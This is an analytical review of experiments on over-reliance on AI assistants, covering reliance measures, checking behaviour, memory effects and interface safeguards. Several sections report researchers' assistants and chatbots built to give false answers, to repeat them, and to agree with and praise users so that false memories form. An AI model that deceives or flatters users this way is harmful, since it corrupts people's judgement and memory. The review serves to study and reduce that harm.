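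Most people who started the survey left after the introduction, which the researchers attribute to the extension that tracked their browsing. Those who stayed knew that the researchers would see which pages they opened, and every question came with a search button. Both the tracking and the button may have led them to check more than they would at home.

### Copying, scrolling and hesitation

In an open-ended task, people can check only part of an answer or edit it, so researchers learn little from a log of opened pages about how people used the assistant's text. Liu and colleagues had 77 participants work with an assistant whose text contained planted errors, and used a browser extension to log clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, deletions and pauses of more than three seconds.

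The researchers cut these logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used a program to group similar windows. Of the 154 resulting groups, they kept the 54 whose members had similar levels of over-reliance. In 18 of these, over-reliance was distinctly high or low. They then examined typical windows by hand and described five patterns.

| Behavior | Task | People with high over-reliance | People with low over-reliance |
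|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip planning | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Reading the task first | Summary and trip planning | Did not show this pattern | Scrolled through the task page, with pauses, near the start |
| Returning to the assistant | Ranking survival items | Went back to its answer for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items on their own |
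| Moving around the text | Summary | Scrolled quickly to a large target and pasted a long block | Placed the cursor precisely and made small edits |
| Hesitating | Ranking survival items | Paused for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chat | Did not show this pattern |

Hesitation is the most useful of the five for judging other records. In a log of time per answer, a long pause looks like care. Here, the participants who paused then asked the same assistant a follow-up question, and they ended up with high over-reliance. A researcher who counted their pauses as checks would have classified some of the most misled participants as vigilant.

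The copying pattern is less informative than it seems, because copying and over-reliance are partly the same measure in the summary and travel tasks. Someone who pastes a paragraph with three planted errors adds three errors to their over-reliance score. Reading the task first doesn't have this problem, because it involves none of the assistant's text.

The patterns also come from few people. The researchers started a new 50-second window every second, so a 15-minute task produces about 850 overlapping windows per person. But the high over-reliance version of returning to the assistant came from seven people, and hesitation came from nine. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data to predict over-reliance from behavior. They had told participants to use the assistant, so the study can't show who would have chosen to work without it.

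### The order of actions in the video experiment

Møller and colleagues recorded the order in which people watched videos and asked the assistant, then sorted every answer into one of eight sequences. The next table describes each sequence and gives the number of answers in it from the third round, when one of the assistants was lying. The "passage" is the part of the video that contains the answer, and watching it means playing more than half of it.

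| What the participant did before answering | Helpful, long | Helpful, short | Deceiving, long | Deceiving, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only watched the passage | 67 | 142 | 76 | 115 |
| Only opened the video, missing the passage | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Only asked the assistant | 261 | 198 | 231 | 180 |
| Watched the passage, then asked | 20 | 33 | 26 | 44 |
| Opened the video but missed the passage, then asked | 19 | 13 | 11 | 4 |
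| Asked, then watched the passage | 44 | 37 | 62 | 71 |
| Asked, then opened the video but missed the passage | 7 | 6 | 22 | 10 |
| Neither watched nor asked | 20 | 33 | 17 | 22 |
| Total | 444 | 468 | 450 | 453 |

These counts show how often people checked the video after asking the assistant. With the helpful assistant and long videos, for 261 + 44 + 7 = 312 answers people asked the assistant first, and for 44 + 7 = 51 of those (16%) they then opened the video. The rate for short videos was 18% (43 of 241). With the deceiving assistant, the rates were 27% for long videos (84 of 315) and 31% for short ones (81 of 261).

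The second round shows how often the same groups checked before the deception began. When people who would later face the deceiving assistant asked the assistant first, they opened the video after 20% of its answers about long videos and 18% of those about short ones. These rates later rose by about 6 points for long videos and 13 for short ones, while the rates in the groups with a helpful assistant fell slightly. The false answers evidently made some people suspicious, but about 70% of those answers still led to no check.

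Participants who open a video don't always find the passage. With the deceiving assistant and long videos, 22 of the 84 attempts ended without the participant playing more than half of the passage. If only successful attempts count, the rate of checking falls from 27% to 20%. The drop is smaller with short videos, from 31% to 27%, because there is less to search. Researchers should report both rates, because the first measures how often people were willing to check and the second how often they reached the evidence.

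Even the full sequence doesn't show why someone took an action. They may open a video because the assistant's answer seemed false, because it was vague or because they were curious. People who watched first and asked afterwards may also have been checking, using the assistant as a second source. Asking "Why did you open the video?" after a few randomly chosen answers would help, although asking too early could prompt people to check the next answer.

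False answers prompted more checks in the video experiment but not in the chatbot study. The kind of falsehood may explain the difference. Yazan and colleagues used wrong answers that are common on the web, such as the claim that Asian elephants were the first non-primates to recognize themselves. The deceiving video assistant invented its answers, and some may have sounded odd. Many participants in the chatbot study also checked everything, so they couldn't check more when the chatbot was wrong.

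### Acceptance, switching and first answers

The simplest measures of reliance are the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. To calculate them, a researcher compares each participant's answer with the advice that person received. Marking answers only as correct or incorrect, as Møller and colleagues did, isn't enough, because a participant who hears "40%" from the assistant and wrongly types "60%" hasn't relied on its advice.

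*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, points out that acceptance rates also count people who already had the same answer as the AI. Many participants in the puzzle experiment probably did. Researchers can identify these people by asking for an answer before showing the advice. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed did this.

Suppose a participant answers 100 questions, sees an assistant's advice on each and then gives a final answer. The invented results are as follows.

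| First answer | Advice | Questions | Final answers that match the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong, same as the advice | Wrong | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong, different from the advice | Wrong | 8 | 6 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's view of their own competence affects their reliance on AI, gives formulas for several common measures. The next table applies four of them and the two acceptance rates to the example. It assumes the participant kept the first answer whenever the final one didn't match the advice.

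| Measure | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right advice | Right advice adopted, by all right advice | 54/60 = 90% |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Wrong advice adopted, by all wrong advice | 26/40 = 65% |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the advice, by all answers | 80/100 = 80% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the advice, by all initial disagreements | 38/58 = 66% |
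| Relative AI reliance | Switches from wrong to right, by cases with a wrong first answer and right advice | 24/30 = 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept, by cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | 12/20 = 60% |

The participant accepted wrong advice 26 times, but had already given the same answer in 12 of those cases, so the 65% acceptance rate overstates the assistant's influence. The switch fraction leaves out cases where the participant already agreed with the assistant, but it counts switches to correct and false answers alike. It would be just as high for someone who switched only to false answers.

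Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, separate the two. A high score on both means a participant gives up wrong answers for right advice and keeps right answers when the advice is wrong. However, the two measures use only half of the 100 questions in the example. They also ignore the six cases in which the participant dropped one wrong answer for another, although the assistant clearly influenced them.

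These two measures would work badly for the Louvre question. Almost all first answers would be wrong, so relative self-reliance would depend on a few lucky guesses. Asking for a first answer may also make people think harder about the advice that follows. In a search task, a group with no assistant is a better baseline.

Numerical answers allow a finer measure called weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. If a participant first guesses 60%, hears 40% from the assistant and settles on 45%, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. Ibrahim and colleagues say that none of the usual measures fits a long conversation well, because people may accept one part of a reply and reject another, or adopt the assistant's framing without its conclusion. For written work, they suggest comparing drafts with the final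 text, both sentence by sentence and paragraph by paragraph.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory quantifies the two qualities Kubsch describes, sensitivity and criterion. It rests on the assumptions that every answer seems sound to a person to some degree, that right answers seem sounder on average, and that the person accepts any answer that seems sound enough to pass a personal threshold. In the standard version, perceived soundness follows one bell curve for right answers and another of equal width for wrong answers.

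Let *H* be the acceptance rate for right advice and *F* the rate for wrong advice. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The two measures are then:

- sensitivity, *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- criterion, *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves, and zero means the person can't tell right advice from wrong. A criterion of zero means the person doesn't lean toward accepting or rejecting advice, and a negative criterion means they lean toward accepting it.

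In Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment, people who consulted the assistant accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The corresponding *z* values are about 1.45 and 0.83, so sensitivity is 1.45 − 0.83 = 0.62 and the criterion is −½ (1.45 + 0.83) = −1.14.

A sensitivity of 0.62 is low. According to the model, someone with this sensitivity who saw a right and a wrong answer side by side would pick the right one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The criterion shows a strong lean toward accepting answers. With the same sensitivity and no lean, people would have accepted about 62% of the right answers and 38% of the wrong ones.

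How far it is sensible to lean toward accepting the assistant's answers depends on how often the assistant is right. Under the model, a criterion of −1.14 maximizes the number of correct decisions to accept or reject when the assistant is right about two-thirds of the time. Shaw and Nave's assistant was right only half the time, but its users had reason to expect it to be right more often.

Calculating sensitivity for a whole group can hide large differences between people. Suppose three-quarters of a group accept everything, and the rest accept 71% of right answers and 19% of wrong ones. The group's overall rates would be 92.75% and 79.75%, almost exactly the rates in the puzzle experiment. But three-quarters of the group would have no sensitivity, and the rest would have a sensitivity of about 1.4. Such a mixture is plausible because some people always look things up and others never do.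 A researcher should therefore calculate the measures for each person, which requires many more questions than the nine in the video experiment.

Yazan and colleagues found that people agreed with the warm chatbot more than with the neutral one when it was wrong, and they conclude that warmth amplifies over-reliance. But the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right (0.66, against 0.72 when it was wrong, in the units of their model), though the estimate for right answers narrowly missed statistical significance. In signal detection terms, these similar increases suggest that warmth made people accept more answers in general, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Warmth also didn't clearly reduce accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. With four options, some people may have moved from one wrong answer to another.

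### When a check is worth making

Nobody can check everything, so a researcher needs some standard for when a person should have checked. A simple benchmark compares the expected benefit with the cost. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *k* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *k* the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* the cost of the mistake and *C* the cost of checking.

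Participants in the video experiment earned $16.28 an hour, which can serve as the price of time spent checking. Suppose the assistant is wrong one time in ten and a check catches 90% of errors. Each check then has a 9% chance (0.1 × 0.9) of preventing a mistake. Finding and reading one sentence in a linked article takes perhaps 10 seconds, which costs 4.5 cents, so the check is worthwhile if the mistake would cost more than about 50 cents. Watching a five-minute clip costs $1.36 and is worthwhile only if the mistake would cost more than about $15.

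Few people would lose that much by being wrong about a museum's cameras, but a wrong dose of medicine could do far more harm. People seem to take such stakes into account to some extent. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth more to them.

Whether checking is worthwhile depends just as much on the error rate. If nine answers in ten are false, as in the deceiving round, checking the clip is worthwhile once a mistake costs more than about $1.70. But participants didn't know that the rate had changed, so the benchmark should use the error rate they could reasonably have expected at the time.

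The formula undervalues early checks. Someone who discovers that the first answer in a round is false has learned something about the other two, so the check can prevent up to three mistakes. The formula also treats *C* and *k* as fixed, although both depend on how a person checks. Skipping through a clip takes less time than watching all of it but makes it easier to miss the passage.

### Mistakes in the analysis

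The most common mistake is probably comparing people who chose to check with people who chose not to. Yazan and colleagues' analysis gives little support for their suggestion that people use a second AI tool to verify answers. Participants who consulted more AI sources were more accurate overall, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual. People who use several AI tools may be more accurate for other reasons.

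The rate of checking after asking has a similar weakness. It covers only answers for which people asked the assistant first, and someone who catches one lie may start with the video next time, which excludes that answer. Dividing by all answers avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the groups at random. Checking was still more common with the deceiving assistant by this measure, so selection didn't create the increase. For long videos, people asked and then opened the video for 11% of answers with the helpful assistant and 19% with the deceiving one. For short videos, they did so for 9% and 18%.

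Another mistake is to treat repeated answers by one person as independent, as the regression in the video experiment may have done. If people give *m* answers each and the correlation between two answers from the same person is *r*, then *n* answers carry about as much information as *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*] independent ones. In the chatbot study, people's habits were so fixed that *r* was probably near 0.8 for opening ordinary pages. Its 1,194 answers would then carry about as much information as 240 independent ones.

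Treating answers from the same person as independent can change a conclusion. For long videos, the rates of checking after asking were 16% and 27%, a difference of 10 points before rounding. If every answer is independent, the margin of error is about 6 points and the difference looks reliable. With up to three answers per person and a correlation of 0.8 between them, the margin grows to about 10 points, as large as the difference. The correlation in the video experiment may be lower, and the short videos show the same increase, so chance is an unlikely explanation for both. But a researcher who had only the long videos should be much less certain than the 6-point margin would justify. Researchers can correct for this by calculating one rate per person or by using a model that gives each participant their own tendency, as Yazan and colleagues did.

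Researchers can also read too much into stable confidence. Møller and colleagues take it as a sign that people struggle to detect false answers, but participants rated their confidence in their own answers, not the assistant's. Someone who notices a suspicious figure, plays the clip and types the correct one has good reason to choose 5 out of 5. Someone who believes the lie may also choose 5, so researchers can't distinguish the two cases from the average rating.

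The increase in checking shows that some people suspected the assistant while average confidence stayed the same. The exit survey came closer to measuring suspicion because participants rated how reliable the assistant's responses had been, but they gave only one rating for all three rounds. In a better design, participants would rate the assistant's answer as soon as they received it, then rate their own final answer separately. The first rating would appear on only a random subset of questions, so that it didn't prompt everyone to check.

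## Does seeing the source first protect people?

In the video experiment, the deceiving assistant lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on short videos and 5.1 on long ones among people who watched the relevant passage, and by 29.1 and 32.5 points among people who didn't. People who have seen the source may be hard to deceive, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Participants decided whether to watch, and few of the watchers had seen the passage before they heard a false answer about it.

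### Who the watchers were

While the assistant was lying, participants watched the relevant passage for 230 of 453 answers about short videos and 164 of 450 about long ones. The table splits these answers by the order of actions that Møller and colleagues logged.

| What the watcher did | Short videos | Long videos |
|---|---|---|
| Watched and never asked the assistant | 115 (50%) | 76 (46%) |
| Asked, then watched | 71 (31%) | 62 (38%) |
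| Watched, then asked | 44 (19%) | 26 (16%) |

Only the results from people who watched the video and then asked the assistant can show whether watching first protects against a false answer. These people gave 9.7% of all short-video answers in that round and 5.8% of all long-video answers. People who never asked received no reply that could mislead them. People who asked and then watched were checking the reply, so their results bear on whether a source can correct a false answer afterwards.

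The paper's text and its counts disagree for short videos, as they do for long ones. The text gives the share of answers made without watching the video as 45%, but the counts imply 49%. Any calculation that combines either percentage with the accuracy figures is therefore approximate.

We can roughly adjust for the people who never asked by assuming they lost nothing. Watchers who did ask then lost an average of about 19 points for short videos (9.4/0.50) and 9 for long ones (5.1/0.54). Nearly all the non-watchers had asked, so the same adjustment raises their losses only slightly, to about 33 and 35 points. The gap between watchers and non-watchers then shrinks from about 20 points to 15 for short videos and barely changes for long ones.

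The adjusted figures still combine people who watched first with people who watched afterwards. Møller and colleagues released their data, so another researcher could calculate accuracy for the 70 answers where people watched and then asked. But if about 80% of those answers were right, the margin of error would be at least 9 points either way. The people who gave them may also be unusual, because someone who has just heard the answer has little reason to ask for it. Many of them may have missed it or been unsure what they had heard. If so, their accuracy would make watching first look less useful than it is.

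By the time the deception began, participants were also watching first less often. In the first round, the same participants watched the video before asking the assistant in 17.7% of short-video answers and 10.4% of long-video answers, nearly twice the later shares.

### Careful people watch more

In the third round, people without an assistant watched the passage for 78% of short-video answers and 70% of long-video answers. People with the deceiving assistant did so for 51% and 36%. Participants who play a long video when an assistant that has been reliable so far could answer at once are probably more careful than average. They may also doubt the assistant more, read the question more closely and type the answer more carefully. Any of these habits could reduce the harm from a false answer, even if watching the passage didn't help.

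Carefulness also distorts the baseline. Suppose, using invented figures, that people who watch long videos even when they have an assistant would score 92% without one, and that everyone else who watches would score 80%. Together they would average about 86%, which is what watchers without an assistant actually scored. Watchers with a deceiving assistant scored 81%, which is 5 points below that average but, in this example, 11 points below what they would have scored alone. Any difference in that direction between the two groups would make the comparison with the average understate the harm.

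The false answers also changed who watched. More people asked and then watched, some presumably because the reply seemed wrong. This left the non-watchers disproportionately made up of people who had found the false answer convincing, so the comparison would favor watchers even if the two groups had started out equally careful.

A researcher could try to measure carefulness and adjust for it, but it's not clear what to measure. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people watched a man handle household items and then received false details, such as that his can of Coke was a Pepsi. The people who accepted these details were not especially prone to errors on other tests of false memory. A score from one test may likewise be a poor predictor of who resists a deceiving assistant.

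Video length is the one influence on viewing that the experiment randomized. People watched short videos more often, and the deceiving assistant lowered overall accuracy by 26 to 28 points for short videos, compared with 33 to 35 for longer ones. That fits the idea that viewing protects people. But the answer is also easier to notice and find again in a short video, and a difference of about 7 points could be due to chance.

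### How viewing could help or fail

Watching the video first could help participants catch a false answer in several ways. A participant who heard that 75% of the Louvre's rooms have cameras may remember the figure when the assistant says 40%. One who has forgotten the figure may still recall that the reporter described most rooms as covered, and find 40% odd. A participant who remembers neither may know that the cameras were mentioned halfway through the clip, and so be able to check the answer in ten seconds instead of two minutes.

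Seeing the source first can't protect participants who weren't listening when the detail came up, and a playback log can't show whether they were. Attention matters a good deal in similar tasks. In *Taking the law into your hands*, Kalis, Dargue and Sweller (2025) had 93 students watch a person perform a series of actions and then answer questions, some of which came with misleading hand gestures. Students told to pay attention gave more correct answers and were misled by the gestures less often. Loftus and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people who lacked sleep when they viewed pictures of a crime later formed more false memories. Lack of sleep after the viewing did not have the same effect.

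Seeing the source can also fail to protect people who later encounter false information about what they saw. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect and have studied it since the 1970s. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents. They asked some viewers how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and for others they replaced "smashed into" with "hit". A week later, the "smashed" group was more likely to report having seen broken glass, although there was none.

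According to Loftus and colleagues, misinformation is more likely to affect memory when it comes long after the event, probably because people are by then less able to notice that it conflicts with what they saw. They may also remember a detail from a later remark but attribute it to the original event. Repetition also strengthens the effect of misinformation, which was clearly larger when researchers gave people false details about a filmed burglary three times instead of once. An assistant instructed to stick to its false claims will repeat them whenever a user asks again.

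Psychologists have disagreed about whether false information changes the original memory or only fills a gap. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued in 1985 that experiments had not shown any damage to the original memory. They thought many people who accept a false detail had never noticed the true one, or had already forgotten it. Loftus and colleagues write that researchers now pay this debate little attention, but it affects how to protect viewers. Telling people what to look for before they watch should help if they mostly fail to notice the detail, but if their memories change afterwards, even attentive viewers will need to go back to the video.

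### Witnesses questioned by a chatbot

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people watch a video and then talk to a misleading chatbot. They showed 200 participants two and a half minutes of silent security-camera footage of an armed robbery at a store, which participants could not pause. After some unrelated tasks, most participants answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the video, five of them misleading. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

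The researchers randomly assigned participants to answer these questions in an ordinary survey, with a scripted chatbot, or with a chatbot running on a language model. A control group skipped the questions. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot. The language model had instructions to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. If a participant said yes to the question about the car, the model said this was correct, added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle, and praised the participant's attention to detail.

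Everyone then answered 25 follow-up questions about what they had seen, and did so again a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people reported as true.

| Condition | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not produce clearly more false memories than the survey, so asking the questions in a chat window made little difference by itself. The language-model chatbot produced more than either, even though it asked the same questions as the scripted one, so its replies evidently caused the increase.

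The number of false memories in the chatbot group remained constant for a week, and Chan and colleagues emphasize that the chatbot's effect did too. But the gap between this group and the control group narrowed from about 26 points to 16, because people in the control group made more mistakes as time passed. People might therefore have come to believe some of what the chatbot planted early even without it.

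Participants who used the language-model chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group. They were still less than half as confident in those as in their true memories, so they had some sense of which memories were weaker.

Some participants may not have misremembered anything and may have just repeated what a police chatbot had confirmed. Loftus and colleagues report that Wiechert and colleagues examined this explanation in 2025 when repeating a classic experiment about a misremembered traffic sign. They concluded that a wish to give the expected answer may play some role, but that memory also plays a substantial one.

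The robbery experiment shows that people can accept false information about a video even after watching it. It can't show how much watching helps, because all 200 participants had seen the video. People who hadn't might have accepted far more than 36.4% of the false details. Chan and colleagues also hid the falsehoods in the background of questions about something else. Someone who asks an assistant how many rooms have cameras is already thinking about the detail that the assistant gets wrong, so having watched the video may protect them better, especially if they can replay it.

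### False details in a conversation about an article

A later experiment from the same group more closely resembled using an assistant to get information. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) gave 180 people an article and then assigned them to one of five conditions. Two groups read a summary of the article, either honest or misleading. Two others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the fifth group did neither. The misleading chatbot worked small falsehoods into the conversation.

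The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. This suggests that false information has a stronger effect when people encounter it in conversation. Similarly, in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an advisor who could argue changed more answers than a one-line hint. A conversation may hold people's attention longer or repeat the false detail, but this design can't separate those two explanations.

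According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the misleading material also made people less confident in what they recalled correctly. The article notes that the study tested memory immediately, used a subject of no personal relevance, and gave participants only one source. Outside the laboratory, people can compare several sources and check the points that matter to them.

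Everyone in this experiment read the article first, so, like the robbery experiment, it doesn't show how much seeing the source protected people. A sixth group that discussed the article with the misleading chatbot without having read it would have shown this.

False information can also come from images and video. In a related study described by the MIT Media Lab, people saw a set of images and later saw versions that AI had edited or turned into video. AI-generated videos of edited images had the strongest effect, producing 2.05 times as many false recollections as the unedited images. In a service that answers questions about media, an altered clip or thumbnail could also interfere with what a viewer remembers of the original.

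### Police reports and body-camera footage

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, participants read an AI-generated police report on it, which was either accurate or contained errors. Despite having read the accurate summary, participants who saw the errors remembered the incident less accurately and judged it differently, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

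The researchers also tested two safeguards: having people actively look for errors, and having them watch footage from an officer's body camera. Both were "largely effective" at reducing the harm. The team's conference abstract on the work, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes the protection as partial. The two descriptions are compatible, and they are more encouraging than the results from chatbots. However, the false information came in a written report, which can't respond to readers' objections or praise them for agreeing, as a chatbot can.

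Footage doesn't always have this effect. CREST's *In the misinformation age remember that your memories might be fake news*, an article from a British center for research on security threats, describes a study in which people watched body-camera footage of an officer striking an unarmed civilian with a baton. They also read the officer's report, which contained many errors, and when later asked about the incident, they often gave answers that matched those errors. The two studies differ in too many ways to show why footage helped more in one than in the other, but together they suggest that watching a source gives people partial protection.

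What people do between seeing an event and hearing a false claim about it may also matter. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (2025), mock witnesses who gave an early account of an event to a carefully managed chatbot or to a person remembered it in more detail and more accurately a week later than those who gave none. The study shows that talking to a chatbot about something one has seen isn't harmful in itself, but because the chatbot didn't mislead the witnesses, it doesn't show whether an early account also helps people resist a lie.

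### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers would have to assign participants at random to three groups. One group would watch the clip and then see the assistant's answer, another would see the answer and then watch, and a third would not watch. To keep exposure equal, the researchers would show recorded answers automatically, as Marcoccia and colleagues did in one of their film experiments. Some participants in each group would get a false answer, some a true one and some none.

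Accuracy would be a poor measure of the result. Hardly anyone can guess that 75% of the Louvre's rooms have cameras, so people who don't watch would score close to zero even without a deceiving assistant, and a false answer could not lower their score. It would look as if the assistant had done them no harm. A better measure is how often people give the particular false answer. If *F* is the share who give it after the assistant does, and *G* the share who give it without having seen it, the assistant's influence is *F* − *G*. The protection from viewing is then

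(*F* − *G*) without viewing − (*F* − *G*) with viewing first

Suppose 80% of people who haven't watched the video answer "40%" after the assistant gives that answer, while only 2% would have guessed it without the assistant. Among people who watched first, the figures are 25% and 1%. The assistant's influence is 78 points among people who haven't watched and 24 among those who have, so watching first reduces it by 54 points. The assistant also gives some true answers, which let researchers check that viewers aren't simply rejecting everything it tells them.

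The delay between viewing and the assistant's answer should also vary, with some participants waiting a few minutes, some a day and some a week. In the video experiment it could not exceed the 15 minutes of a round. People often ask about something they watched days ago, and if protection depends on memory, it should fade over that time. Half of the participants should still have access to the clip after first watching it. Any additional protection in this half would come from being able to rewatch the clip, and the playback log would show whether they find the passage faster than first-time viewers.

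The researchers could find out who noticed the detail by asking some viewers about it before the assistant answers. They should ask only a random subset, because answering the question may strengthen the memory.

Such an experiment needs about 290 independent answers in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of people who adopt a false answer. The video experiment had 70 in the crucial group, the people who watched the video and then asked the assistant.

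One objection to requiring people to watch a clip is that they may pay less attention than people who choose to. Researchers could instead encourage some participants to watch first, for example with a small bonus, and leave the choice to them. Suppose the bonus raises the share who watch first from 10% to 60% and lowers the share who adopt the false answer from 70% to 50%. The 20-point fall comes from the additional 50% who watched, so watching first reduced adoption among them by 20/0.5 = 40 points. This calculation assumes that the bonus affects people's answers only by getting them to watch. If it also makes them suspicious of the assistant, the estimate will be too high.

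## Which warnings, citations and interface changes make people check

Researchers can pay people to watch a clip before they hear an assistant's answer, but a company with millions of users has to rely mostly on what it puts on the screen. It can add a warning, state how often the assistant is right, highlight doubtful words, cite sources, or withhold the answer until the user has tried the question. Experiments suggest that these changes can matter, as do payment, feedback and a chatbot's warmth.

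A change that lowers acceptance of right answers as much as wrong ones makes people warier but no better at telling them apart. Suppose a warning lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 80% to 60% and of right answers from 95% to 75%. If the assistant is right 90 times in 100, then over 100 answers the warning makes a user reject 18 more right answers and only two more wrong ones.

### General warnings

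The easiest measure to add is a line of text saying that the assistant can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu tested the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" on medical students, in a trial described in Blanchard and colleagues' review of AI advisors that organizations offer to customers, patients or staff. The students who saw the notice took the chatbot's diagnostic advice about as readily as those who didn't. In a 2025 experiment, Spearing and colleagues taught people to be skeptical of AI as a source. Their general trust in AI fell, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before.

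A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it gives users no reason to check one answer more carefully than another. When Cabrera, Perer and Hong told people where an AI system tended to fail, people became better at catching its errors in three kinds of task. If tests found that a video assistant often misreads figures shown on screen, it could warn users about that. Blanchard and colleagues call such targeted information promising, but they found no experiment that compared error-prone topics with safer ones.

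They also found few studies of organizations' own assistants in real use, so most of this evidence comes from other settings. An airline's customers, for example, may trust its chatbot more than an anonymous one in an experiment. A warning may not protect the organization from liability. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

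### Stating how often the assistant is right

A company could replace the vague warning with the assistant's accuracy rate. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with 545 people and transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American game show from the 1950s in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants read five transcripts, guessed who was telling the truth in each, then saw an AI advisor's guesses and could switch to them. The researchers selected the guesses so that the advisor was right about one, two or three of the five transcripts. They told only some participants how accurate it was.

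| Advisor's accuracy | Switched, accuracy not stated | Switched, accuracy stated | Final accuracy, not stated | Final accuracy, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

People who didn't know the advisor's accuracy switched about equally often whether it was good or bad. On average, they expected it to be right about three times in five. Stating the accuracy therefore reduced switching for the two less accurate advisors but made little difference for the best one, which was about as accurate as people expected.

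It is less clear whether disclosure helped people find the truth. Bhattacharya and colleagues emphasize that people with the worst advisor ended up 5 points less accurate than their own first guesses if they didn't know its accuracy, and about as accurate as their first guesses if they did. But both groups finished at about the same level. The uninformed group lost more because it had started higher, at about 31% compared with 25%, and that gap could be due to chance.

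Users also can't tell from a percentage which answers are wrong. People who learned that their advisor was right only one time in five could reasonably ignore it, but their own guesses were wrong about three times in four. An accurate figure for a good assistant could even discourage checking. Labeling the video assistant "right about 90% of the time" would have been accurate for the first two rounds, but would probably have made people more vulnerable in the third.

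### Highlighting doubtful numbers

A more precise signal marks the words or numbers that are likely to be wrong. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, first measured how often people missed errors without such a signal. They asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and others used a search tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

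The AI tool cut the average time per decision from 3.4 minutes to 1.6, and on the first four pairs its users were about as accurate as people using ordinary search. The researchers had chosen the fifth pair because the model tended to give one car's cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down. On that pair, 93% of the people using ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the AI tool. All 24 people who got a right comparison from the tool chose the right car. All 27 who got a wrong one chose the wrong car, and none of them went back to check a particular car or measurement.

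In a second experiment, with 120 people, the researchers tested coloring the measurements in the AI tool's replies. They used GPT-3, which reports the probability it assigned to each piece of text it produced. Numbers with a probability of 50% or less appeared in red. One group saw only this red coloring, another also saw the more probable numbers in green, and a third saw plain text.

On the third pair, which the tool usually got wrong, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlighting and 58% of those who saw both colors. Accuracy on the two easier pairs was similar in all three groups, so the colors didn't make people reject good answers. The colors also prompted more checks when the tool's first answer was likely to be wrong. Among people with highlighting who began by asking for the whole comparison, 24 made five follow-up queries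 in total on the second pair, where the first answer was right, and 31 made 15 on the third.

The conditions were unusually favorable, however. The researchers showed most of the false numbers in red and gave the model the true measurements for any follow-up query, so asking again exposed the error. A real assistant might repeat it. Many real errors also come with high confidence. If the colors had flagged only half the errors, and people had treated the rest as they treated plain text, accuracy with both colors would have been about 42% instead of 58%. It might have been lower still, because a false number in green looks as if somebody has checked it.

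Highlighting was less effective in an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, which Blanchard and colleagues summarize. The 400 participants received AI advice on logic questions and on estimating quantities in images, and the experiment tested a disclaimer, highlighting, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each measure reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but in general none made people better at telling good advice from bad. A participant who sees a highlighted step in a logical argument still has to work out whether it is wrong, whereas participants in the car experiment could find out with one more query.

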